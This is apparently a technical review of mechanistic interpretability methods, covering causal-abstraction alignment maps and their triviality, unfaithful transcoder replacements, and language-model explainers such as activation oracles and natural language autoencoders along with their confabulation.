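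The next experiment tested language models from the Pythia family on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave it to", where the answer is B, or "A and B … B gave it to", where the answer is A. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task and those with 31 and 70 million did not, but reversible networks aligned the algorithm with all four. Alignment was perfect for *untrained* models of every size. After training, it was somewhat lower for the two small models, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which makes information harder to extract.

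These last results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The table for four inputs helps explain how they are possible. The network's ordinary answers fill only the diagonal, 4 of the 16 cells. With 1,000 inputs, they would fill 1,000 of a million cells. A flexible enough map can therefore reach almost 100% IIA on a network that gets every ordinary input wrong, if the network's later layers can still produce every answer.

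### Two algorithms for one network

The most direct test used networks for which Sutter and colleagues knew the right algorithm. Let p, q and r each say whether a pair of objects matches. These two formulas always give the same answer:

(p and q) or (q and r) = q and (p or r)

The algorithm on the left has the variables "p and q" and "q and r". The one on the right has the variables q and "p or r". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the left algorithm's variables in its second layer and another to hold the right algorithm's. They then tried to align each network with both algorithms at that layer. These are the approximate IIAs:

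| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for the left algorithm | IIA for the right algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left algorithm | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| Left algorithm | Reversible network | near 100% | near 100% |
| Right algorithm | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| Right algorithm | Reversible network | 100% | 100% |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while the reversible networks distinguished the two algorithms barely or not at all. If q is false, both of the left algorithm's variables are false whatever p and r are, so those two values alone don't determine "p or r". The reversible network could presumably recover it because the layer still contained small traces of the original input.

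This comparison works much like a control task, since an alignment map should do better on the algorithm that a network uses than on a rival. The linear maps had margins of about 25 and 35 points, and the reversible networks had almost none. Researchers seldom know the right algorithm, so they usually can't run this exact test, but they can always try to align a rival. Sutter and colleagues note that Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to intervention methods in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of linguistic tasks. Arora and colleagues also found that such methods sometimes score above chance on random models.

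### The non-linear representation dilemma

Linear maps would miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, such as a token's position in the small recurrent networks that encode it by the size of the token's vector. Unrestricted maps can find variables even when the network doesn't have them. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, which was also the problem in the older dispute about probes. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features are linear, and otherwise examining how IIA changes with the map's complexity.

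The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the name task only around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and linear maps came close only on the fully trained model. The trained model therefore needed a simpler map than the untrained one, much as real labels needed a shorter code than random ones in the work on probes.

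IIA with linear maps followed the model's own accuracy fairly closely, which makes the linear reading attractive. Sutter and colleagues say they share this intuition but can't justify it formally. But IIA with linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so a linear map may learn part of the task too.

Testing on different inputs is a more promising check. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, reversible networks still aligned perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had probably learned something about particular names.

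But testing on new inputs isn't always enough, because a map can learn a general rule, such as how to compare two vectors, and apply it to inputs it has never seen. The objects in the equality task were random vectors, so nearly every test object was new, and the map for the untrained network still reached over 80%. The two-algorithm experiment also used random vectors, and the rival algorithm passed. Changing the names exposed maps that had no trained computation to rely on, but it has not been shown to reveal which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

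### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier. Suppose a physical system implements a program whenever some mapping matches its successive states to the program's. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of different physical states, so someone could match the first of these to the program's first state, the second to its second, and so on. The rock would then implement the program. Geiger and colleagues trace the best-known *triviality arguments* of this kind to Hilary Putnam and John Searle, and an earlier version to Ian Hinckfuss.

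David Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if the mapping divides the system into parts that correspond to parts of the program, and those parts affect each other as the program specifies. Matching a sequence of a rock's states isn't enough, because the sequence doesn't show what would have happened with a different input.

Causal abstraction has this kind of requirement, since it tests what happens when someone changes one part and leaves the others alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. They write that, with unrestricted mappings and a few minimal conditions, "every neural network implements every algorithm".

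One answer is to specify the allowed mappings as part of the claim. Nearly every network that solves the task implements the algorithm under some invertible map, so we learn almost nothing from being told that a particular network does. The claim that it implements the algorithm under a rotation is more informative because it is specific and could be false.

Geiger and colleagues still accept the second claim as a genuine, if minimal, case of implementation, because the map gives a person full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. This control is real but adds little, because by the theorem's third assumption, anyone who can write arbitrary activations into a layer can already produce any answer. The map only records which activation produces which answer.

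They add that an implementation may still fail to *explain* a system's behaviour. Suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows pointing up and down. A good explanation lets us predict such cases. A map unrelated to how the system works is unlikely to do so, because nothing ensures that it will give new objects the right values. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether language models would succeed on altered versions of a task, for example when a prompt gave prices in an unfamiliar currency.

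They also write that Sutter and colleagues had striking difficulty finding the required maps, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms. The difficulty of training therefore offers less protection than they suggest.

### Checking the map and its blocks

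In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) examine what an alignment map preserves. They start from a network whose coordinates a researcher has already divided into blocks, with one concept per block, and prove which further changes of coordinates preserve every possible causal abstraction. The researcher can rewrite the coordinates within a block in any invertible way, and can move coordinates around while keeping track of which block each belongs to. Any other invertible change breaks at least one possible causal abstraction, though a particular one may survive.

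Their example of a harmful change is the XOR map from the four-input case. Setting d to 0 changes one variable in the coordinates (d, b), but in the network's own coordinates it means copying b into a, so the value written into a depends on the input. Setting a to 0 needs no information about b. In this precise sense, a is a separate part of the network and d is not. But Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks as given, and someone who started from (d, b) would find that a was the mixture. The reason to start from a and b has to come from elsewhere, for example from the output weights, which act on the two bits separately.

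Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work the same way without proposing an algorithm for either. They measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, compared with variants of each network that should share its algorithm. To test the measure, they hard-coded six methods of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, different methods based on sorting scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with methods based on counting. The measure doesn't need a powerful map, but it relies on linear similarity being the right kind, so two networks that store the same variable in different nonlinear forms might appear unrelated.

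Another approach is to look at where an alignment fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are again comparisons. At one position in layer 7, a linear map for the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. The researchers linked two inputs if swapping worked in both directions, then looked for groups in which at least 98% of pairs were linked.

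The inputs fell into one group where p and q were both true, so the answer was always "yes", and another where they were not, so the answer was r. Swaps mostly worked within each group and often failed between them, which suggests that the supposed variable for the answer contained only r. The score fits this. If p, q and r are each true half the time, swapping r alone fails to give the predicted output only when r is false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs has both p and q true. These cases make up 0.5 × 0.375, or about 19%, of swaps, so IIA should be about 81%. When Li and colleagues added "p and q" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, they recovered the rest of the formula.

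This method works only if the map is too weak to hide the mistake. If a reversible network made every swap succeed, all the inputs would fall into one group, and we wouldn't notice the missing variable.

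## Can a replacement match the model's outputs and compute them differently?

A *transcoder* is a sparse network that replaces one of a model's layers, whereas an alignment map leaves the layers in place and rewrites the activations between them. Researchers train the transcoder to predict the layer's output from its input, so that they can read the transcoder's weights instead of the layer's. If the transcoder reaches the same outputs by different steps, its weights don't describe how the layer computes them.

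### From transcoders to circuits

The neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, approximated such a layer with a much wider one in which few units are active at once:

z = ReLU(Wx + c), ŷ = Dz + b

Apart from the offset b, these are the formulas of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but ŷ has to match the layer's output y instead of its input x. Training minimises

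‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. Suppose latent i in an early layer writes along direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer reads along direction eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The factor in brackets depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. With SAEs, a latent's effect on a later latent passes through the original layer's neurons, and its strength changes with the input. A researcher who sees a latent for Polish surnames activate a later latent on one text would not know whether it does so on others.

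*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later layer, using a separate direction for each. The largest transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million latents. Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers gives a *replacement model*. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but without much confidence.

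To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy of the model by fixing the attention patterns at the original's values and adding back the transcoder's error at each layer. They draw an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are mostly active latents and the arrows show how much each contributes to the next. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote latents for their first letters, which promote the answer "DAG".

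The corrected copy matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this is no evidence for the graph, because the corrections would produce an exact match with any transcoder. If the transcoder always output zero, for example, the corrections would supply each layer's entire output.

### Why modelling a computation is riskier

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that researchers, including himself, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE's directions may be a poor guide to the model's computation, but if they add up to the activation, they still validly describe that activation. A transcoder also describes how a layer gets from its input to its output, and that description can be wrong even if the transcoder's outputs match the layer's on all the training data.

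A replacement has *mechanistic faithfulness* if it computes its results by the same steps as the original network. Without it, the replacement may follow a different rule that matches the network's outputs on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement to a model organism in biology. In both cases researchers study a substitute, and their findings apply to the original only to the extent that the two work alike.

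### A layer that takes absolute values

Olah's example, which he presents as preliminary, is a layer that turns every number into its absolute value. Two ReLUs per coordinate are enough:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each coordinate is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer learns almost exactly these ReLUs. Olah then made one input much more common:

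p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

When the input p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that was active on p and wrote p to the output. The latents for the first three coordinates stopped activating on p. The layer doesn't treat p differently from other inputs, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network hadn't.

Here is a simplified transcoder of this kind for non-negative inputs. The memorising latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it writes to all three outputs. The ordinary latent for the first coordinate is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the other two follow the same pattern.

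| First three inputs | Layer's output | Active latents | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | one ordinary | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | the memorising one | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | two ordinary | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder is right on the repeated input and whenever only one of the three coordinates is active. It fails when exactly two of them are 1, which rarely happens if most coordinates are 0.

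Olah says a transcoder will memorise in this way only if an input recurs in the training data and training penalises active latents. The faithful solution uses three active latents for p and the memorising solution uses one, so if p makes up 5% of the data, memorising it reduces the average number of active latents per input by 0.1. Training favours this reduction only because of the penalty, and the reduction would be negligible if p rarely appeared. When Olah varied the frequency of the repeated input and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

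He used a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which levels off as a latent becomes more active, so it roughly counts the active latents. With the ordinary penalty on the latents' total activation, the transcoders learned duplicate latents and were messier.

Language models memorise some texts too, so a latent that is active only on one well-known passage may be faithful. The transcoder's weights can't show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

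### Matching the Jacobian

One can detect the memorising latent from how the output responds to small changes. A layer's *Jacobian* is the table of these responses, with ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j. For the first three coordinates at p, the layer and the simplified transcoder have these Jacobians:

| | Layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Response of y₁ to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Response of y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
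| Response of y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both give the right output at p, but in the transcoder, every output depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two tables, summed over all entries:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

In this example, the penalty is 6 because six entries are off by 1. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, each Jacobian would have almost 17 million entries, far too many to compute at every training step. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results, which takes little compute because neither Jacobian has to be written out. If the entries of v are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average of ‖(J_layer − J_transcoder)v‖² is exactly the full penalty. In the example, if each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, two of the eight possible vectors give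 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is 6.

With this penalty, the memorising latent disappeared, although the ordinary latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly off.

A transcoder can correct its Jacobian while keeping the memorising latent by adding latents with large weights and very negative offsets. Such a latent can have a value of only 0.01 at p and still respond steeply to small changes there, so it barely affects the output or a penalty on total activity but can change the Jacobian a great deal. Three of them would be enough to correct the table above. A penalty on the number of active latents would remove the advantage of doing this, because four latents would be active at p, compared with three in the faithful transcoder. The tanh penalty helps for the same reason.

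Olah doesn't want a transcoder to perfectly match how a real model's output responds to changes, because real models have superposition. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help compute other things. When the feature is active, the output responds strongly to changes in that feature and weakly to changes in nine other directions. These weak responses are a side effect of sharing neurons, so a transcoder that reproduced them would be modelling interference.

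*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of existing transcoders with those of the layers they replace. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. Latents that nearly copied a single neuron reached this score by themselves, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05.

Superposition might explain part of the low total. It explains the 0.05 less well, because a latent that captured a feature spread over many neurons should match the layer's strong response to that feature. The other latents were also less likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start. They caution that they compared only responses to small changes, not the effects of interventions.

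*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the original layer and trains one SAE on its input and another on its output, using the Jacobian to make each output latent depend on few input latents.

### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom than transcoders trained separately for each layer, because a latent in the first layer can write directly to the last. This is useful when a model repeats itself across layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave Ameisen and colleagues a seven-step path consisting only of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this to latents in layer 1. It also shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the per-layer graph also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph left out. Ameisen and colleagues accept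 that if the model really does this, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from 2026, shows that training can reward this kind of omission even when the missing step is essential. Its toy network receives four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

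e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no latents in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer latents each activated on one of the four inputs with the answer "yes" and wrote the results of both layers directly. The transcoder therefore shows i coming straight from a, b, c and d, although the network computes it from e, f, g and h. If e, f, g and h are set to zero before the second layer, the network's i is always 0, while the transcoder's i is still 1 for every "yes".

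The lookup table incurs a smaller penalty because it uses fewer latents. When the answer is "yes", it needs one latent, whereas following the network's steps takes two in the first layer and one in the second. Writing to more layers adds little to the usual penalty, which depends on the combined length of all the directions a latent writes along. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of √9 = 3, while nine separate latents would have a total of 9.

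New inputs can reveal the difference. In a simple version of the lookup table, i is the sum of four latents, ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. This version agrees with the network on all 16 original inputs, but for a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network gives i = 1 and the lookup table gives i = 0.

A replacement whose outputs differ from the model's is unfaithful, but one whose outputs match may still compute them differently. For example, two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. No input will distinguish them by their outputs, but changing an intermediate result can. Such a difference in method may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the model works out an answer or recalls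 it.

### Evidence from language models

The evidence that this happens in real models is weaker, because nobody knows the right circuits in advance. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. This fits the theory that cross-layer transcoders move computation into earlier layers. However, a review of circuit tracing by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others includes a report of cross-layer transcoders in which the number of active latents generally rose from layer to layer and dropped only near the end.

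A more specific case is Gemma 2 2B's recitation of the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "sublicense, and/or". Attribution with per-layer transcoders traced this prediction partly to latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model prefer "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching latents, and its graph suggested that the model had only memorised the text.

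The steering result shows that the model responds to these directions, and the new prompts show that they aren't specific to the licence. This favours the per-layer account but doesn't prove it, because per-layer transcoders can also learn latents with no counterpart in the model, as in the absolute-value example. Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence against the cross-layer connections. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron.

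### Tracing a mechanism that researchers already knew

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that researchers had already partly explained by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year.

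Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder had about 590,000 latents and predicted the right token 59% of the time. Several of its most influential latents for this prompt promoted large numbers, and the texts that activated them most strongly often involved comparing numbers. But some of them hardly depended on the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". The earlier account had no clear equivalent of this latent.

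The method therefore found relevant parts of the mechanism without the original study's laborious experiments, but it divided the computation differently. Some of the differences may come from Goodfire's analysis, which selected the latents using a single prompt and measured each one's effect in isolation.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Attribution graphs for the same task show a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its arrangement. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

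### How much room is there to diverge?

A transcoder has much less freedom than a program that only has to produce the right final answer. Olah points out that it has to predict the true result of each layer using a single nonlinear step. Two sorting programs can return the same list, but if they also had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably be the same program.

The Boolean network shows that this argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders. The unfaithful transcoder got e, f, g and h right as well as i, so it matched the true state after both layers. It could do this because everything in the network depends on the four inputs, which its first layer could read. Matching every state is a strong constraint only if the replacement must also compute each state from the previous one.

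A per-layer transcoder has to match its own layer's output, but it can compute that output differently. The residual stream still carries a, b, c and d when it reaches the second layer, so a per-layer transcoder there could have used the same four-latent lookup table and ignored the intermediate results e, f, g and h. The one the researchers trained read only those four intermediate results, as the real layer does.

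Because these constraints don't guarantee faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues also test their graphs by changing activations in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that this check is partly independent of the transcoder, since a misleading replacement would tend to predict effects that the original doesn't show. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first latent.

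These tests also have limits. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several latents at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the layer where the effect was largest. Scores based on interventions can also mislead when they reward matching outputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits made of a model's own components. In 13% to 24% of pairs, a standard score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well higher than the other.

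Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original model. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph therefore shows a latent's effects on the next few layers more reliably than its effects much later in the model.

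## What happens when the explainer is itself a language model?

A person or another model has to name the latents of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. Some newer tools instead describe an activation directly in English. Their explainer is a language model, usually a trained copy of the model it explains (the *target*). It has far more capacity than any probe, and it starts with everything the target learned about the world.

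### Asking questions about an activation

*LatentQA*, a method by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, the target model might receive an instruction to talk like a pirate, followed by a conversation. The explainer receives activations from that conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training makes the explainer more likely to give the correct answer, which the instruction determines.

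Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, aimed for an explainer that can answer any question. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives. The activations enter at placeholder tokens in the question. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at each placeholder becomes

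h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the target's activation. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers arrive at a similar size.

Training depends only on whether the answer is right, so an oracle that guesses the answer from a few recognisable words does as well as one that reads it from the activation.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Known answers are hard to come by for the questions that matter most, such as why a model did something. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a training signal that doesn't need them. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the target. The *verbaliser* receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only the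 description and predicts the activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where h is the true activation and ĥ(z) the prediction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a small error more likely.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English. Both parts are therefore first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts behind the activations, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to that style. In some early runs that skipped the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction improved. On three Claude models, the finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% just after training on the summaries.

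### Answers that need no activation

Researchers speak of *text inversion* when an explainer recovers the input from the activation and then answers from that text and its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether earlier benchmarks could detect this. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. One explainer had trained on LatentQA. Another method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model. For comparison, the same language model answered from the input text without seeing any activations. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact:

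| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Reading the activations gave no advantage, so a high score on these questions can't show that an explainer reveals anything about the target model beyond that model's input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method averaged 64%, compared with 61% for the LatentQA explainer on the same layer.

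To separate the explainer's knowledge from the target's, they invented people and trained only the target on their biographies. In one version, attributes such as country and favourite food fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. A second version shuffled the attributes, and a third used made-up names and attributes. These are the accuracies for country of origin:

| Method | Stereotypical | Shuffled | Made-up |
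|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer trained on LatentQA | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| Text only | 36% | 2% | 0% |

The LatentQA explainer did well only where someone could guess the country from the name. When given activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, it matched the original, stereotypical answers better than the shuffled ones.

The zeros are harder to interpret, because the target's activations may have held little of the information. In a related test with at most ten possible values per attribute, a linear probe trained on those activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reverse experiment is clearer. The explainer had learned the made-up biographies and the target had not, so an explainer that reported only what the target knew should have failed. The LatentQA explainer was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.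 Guessing among ten values might explain the 12% but hardly the 45%, so the explainer was reporting facts that the target did not have.

### Secrets that are not in the text

Text inversion can't explain everything these tools find. Karvonen and colleagues applied an oracle to 20 models trained to play the game Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word but never uses it. The prompts didn't contain the word. The oracle's own weights couldn't supply it either, because the oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before the Taboo training. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is much better evidence that the answer depends on the activation than any score on currencies or sports.

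Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles often give false details or answers too vague to be wrong. They trained oracles on new questions designed to resist text inversion. A language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and asked questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This and other changes raised the oracles' score on the paper's benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

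They also asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On a version of the Taboo test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it left answers for only 19.4% of the cases. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses, but it wouldn't filter out a guess that the oracle makes every time, such as guessing a person's country from their name.

Oracles can also miss information that the activations contain. On a test for flattery, an oracle based on Qwen scored 50%, no better than chance. Bauer and colleagues found that it answered "no" to nearly everything, but its *relative* preference for "yes" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Oracles can also do better with more activations. When asked why a model was about to change course, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 using the final token's activation and 2.10 using activations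 from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than that of a language model given the full text. On several narrower tasks, however, oracles with extra training never did better than a linear probe.

### What reconstruction rewards

An NLA's description of an activation can contain enough information to rebuild the activation and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model. Rebuilding seems to test the description, since an inaccurate one should make the activation hard to rebuild, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that rebuilding requires only enough information to identify the activation.

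Suppose the network that outputs 2a + b has the activation (0, 1), and the verbaliser describes it as "a differs from b, and b is 1". Only one activation fits this description, so the reconstructor can rebuild it perfectly, although the network never computes whether the bits differ. The reconstruction error could be zero even if the description were false. If the verbaliser always swapped 0 and 1, the reconstructor would learn to swap them back.

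In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such private codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories and market scenes whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, reconstruction came to depend on some false claims. When Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had not been trained on the pair's descriptions, the share of claims in these codes that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

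Private codes seem less important in the large NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. These changes would probably have broken a code that relied on particular wording.

Dingeto found a different weakness in a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions with false ones, one at a time, made reconstruction worse in only about 2% of cases. The score came mostly from the descriptions' general gist. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But a linear probe recovered specific facts much less accurately than the gist, so many of the details in the descriptions may not have been in the activations.

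### Does confabulation fall as reconstruction improves?

Researchers call such invented details *confabulation*. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Confabulation stayed roughly constant during training on the Claude models, even though removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, which would lead one to expect training to reduce it.

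In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and found that the explanations tended to get worse as reconstruction improved. An index averaging the growth in unsupported claims and in writing defects correlated with reconstruction quality over training at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the source text did not support 76% to 93% of claims. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

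These results fit together if a false detail can carry useful information. For example, a wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor find the right region of activations. The figure of 76% to 93% needs some care because the judge compared claims with the text before the activation. A correct report that the model plans to end a line with "rabbit" could therefore count as unsupported. But many of the errors plainly contradict the text, such as several different wrong names for a person the text names.

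Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which ignores some kinds of correct information. NLAs scale activations to length 1. If the predicted activation u also has length 1, then ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u, and the average error over all activations that fit a description is

2 − 2μ·u

where μ is their mean. The description therefore affects the best possible error only through that mean. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The mean is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the remaining two also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gains nothing.

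An alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), the noisy copy is (0.4, 0.4), and signal and noise are equally strong. Without the description, the best estimate is about (0.26, 0.26), because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally plausible. With the description "horizontal", the best estimate is about (0.51, 0) and the squared error falls from 0.62 to 0.24, so the verbaliser is rewarded for writing "horizontal".

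On the same three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in confabulation and fewer writing defects. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour unsupported wording, because it also depends on predicting activations and doesn't check claims against the source.

### Knowledge that a model does not report

Evaluations based on facts in the input can't show what an NLA adds for someone who already has the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for properties that Qwen3-8B fails to report when asked: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They asked Qwen for each property in 32 different phrasings, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random places in the text.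 For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

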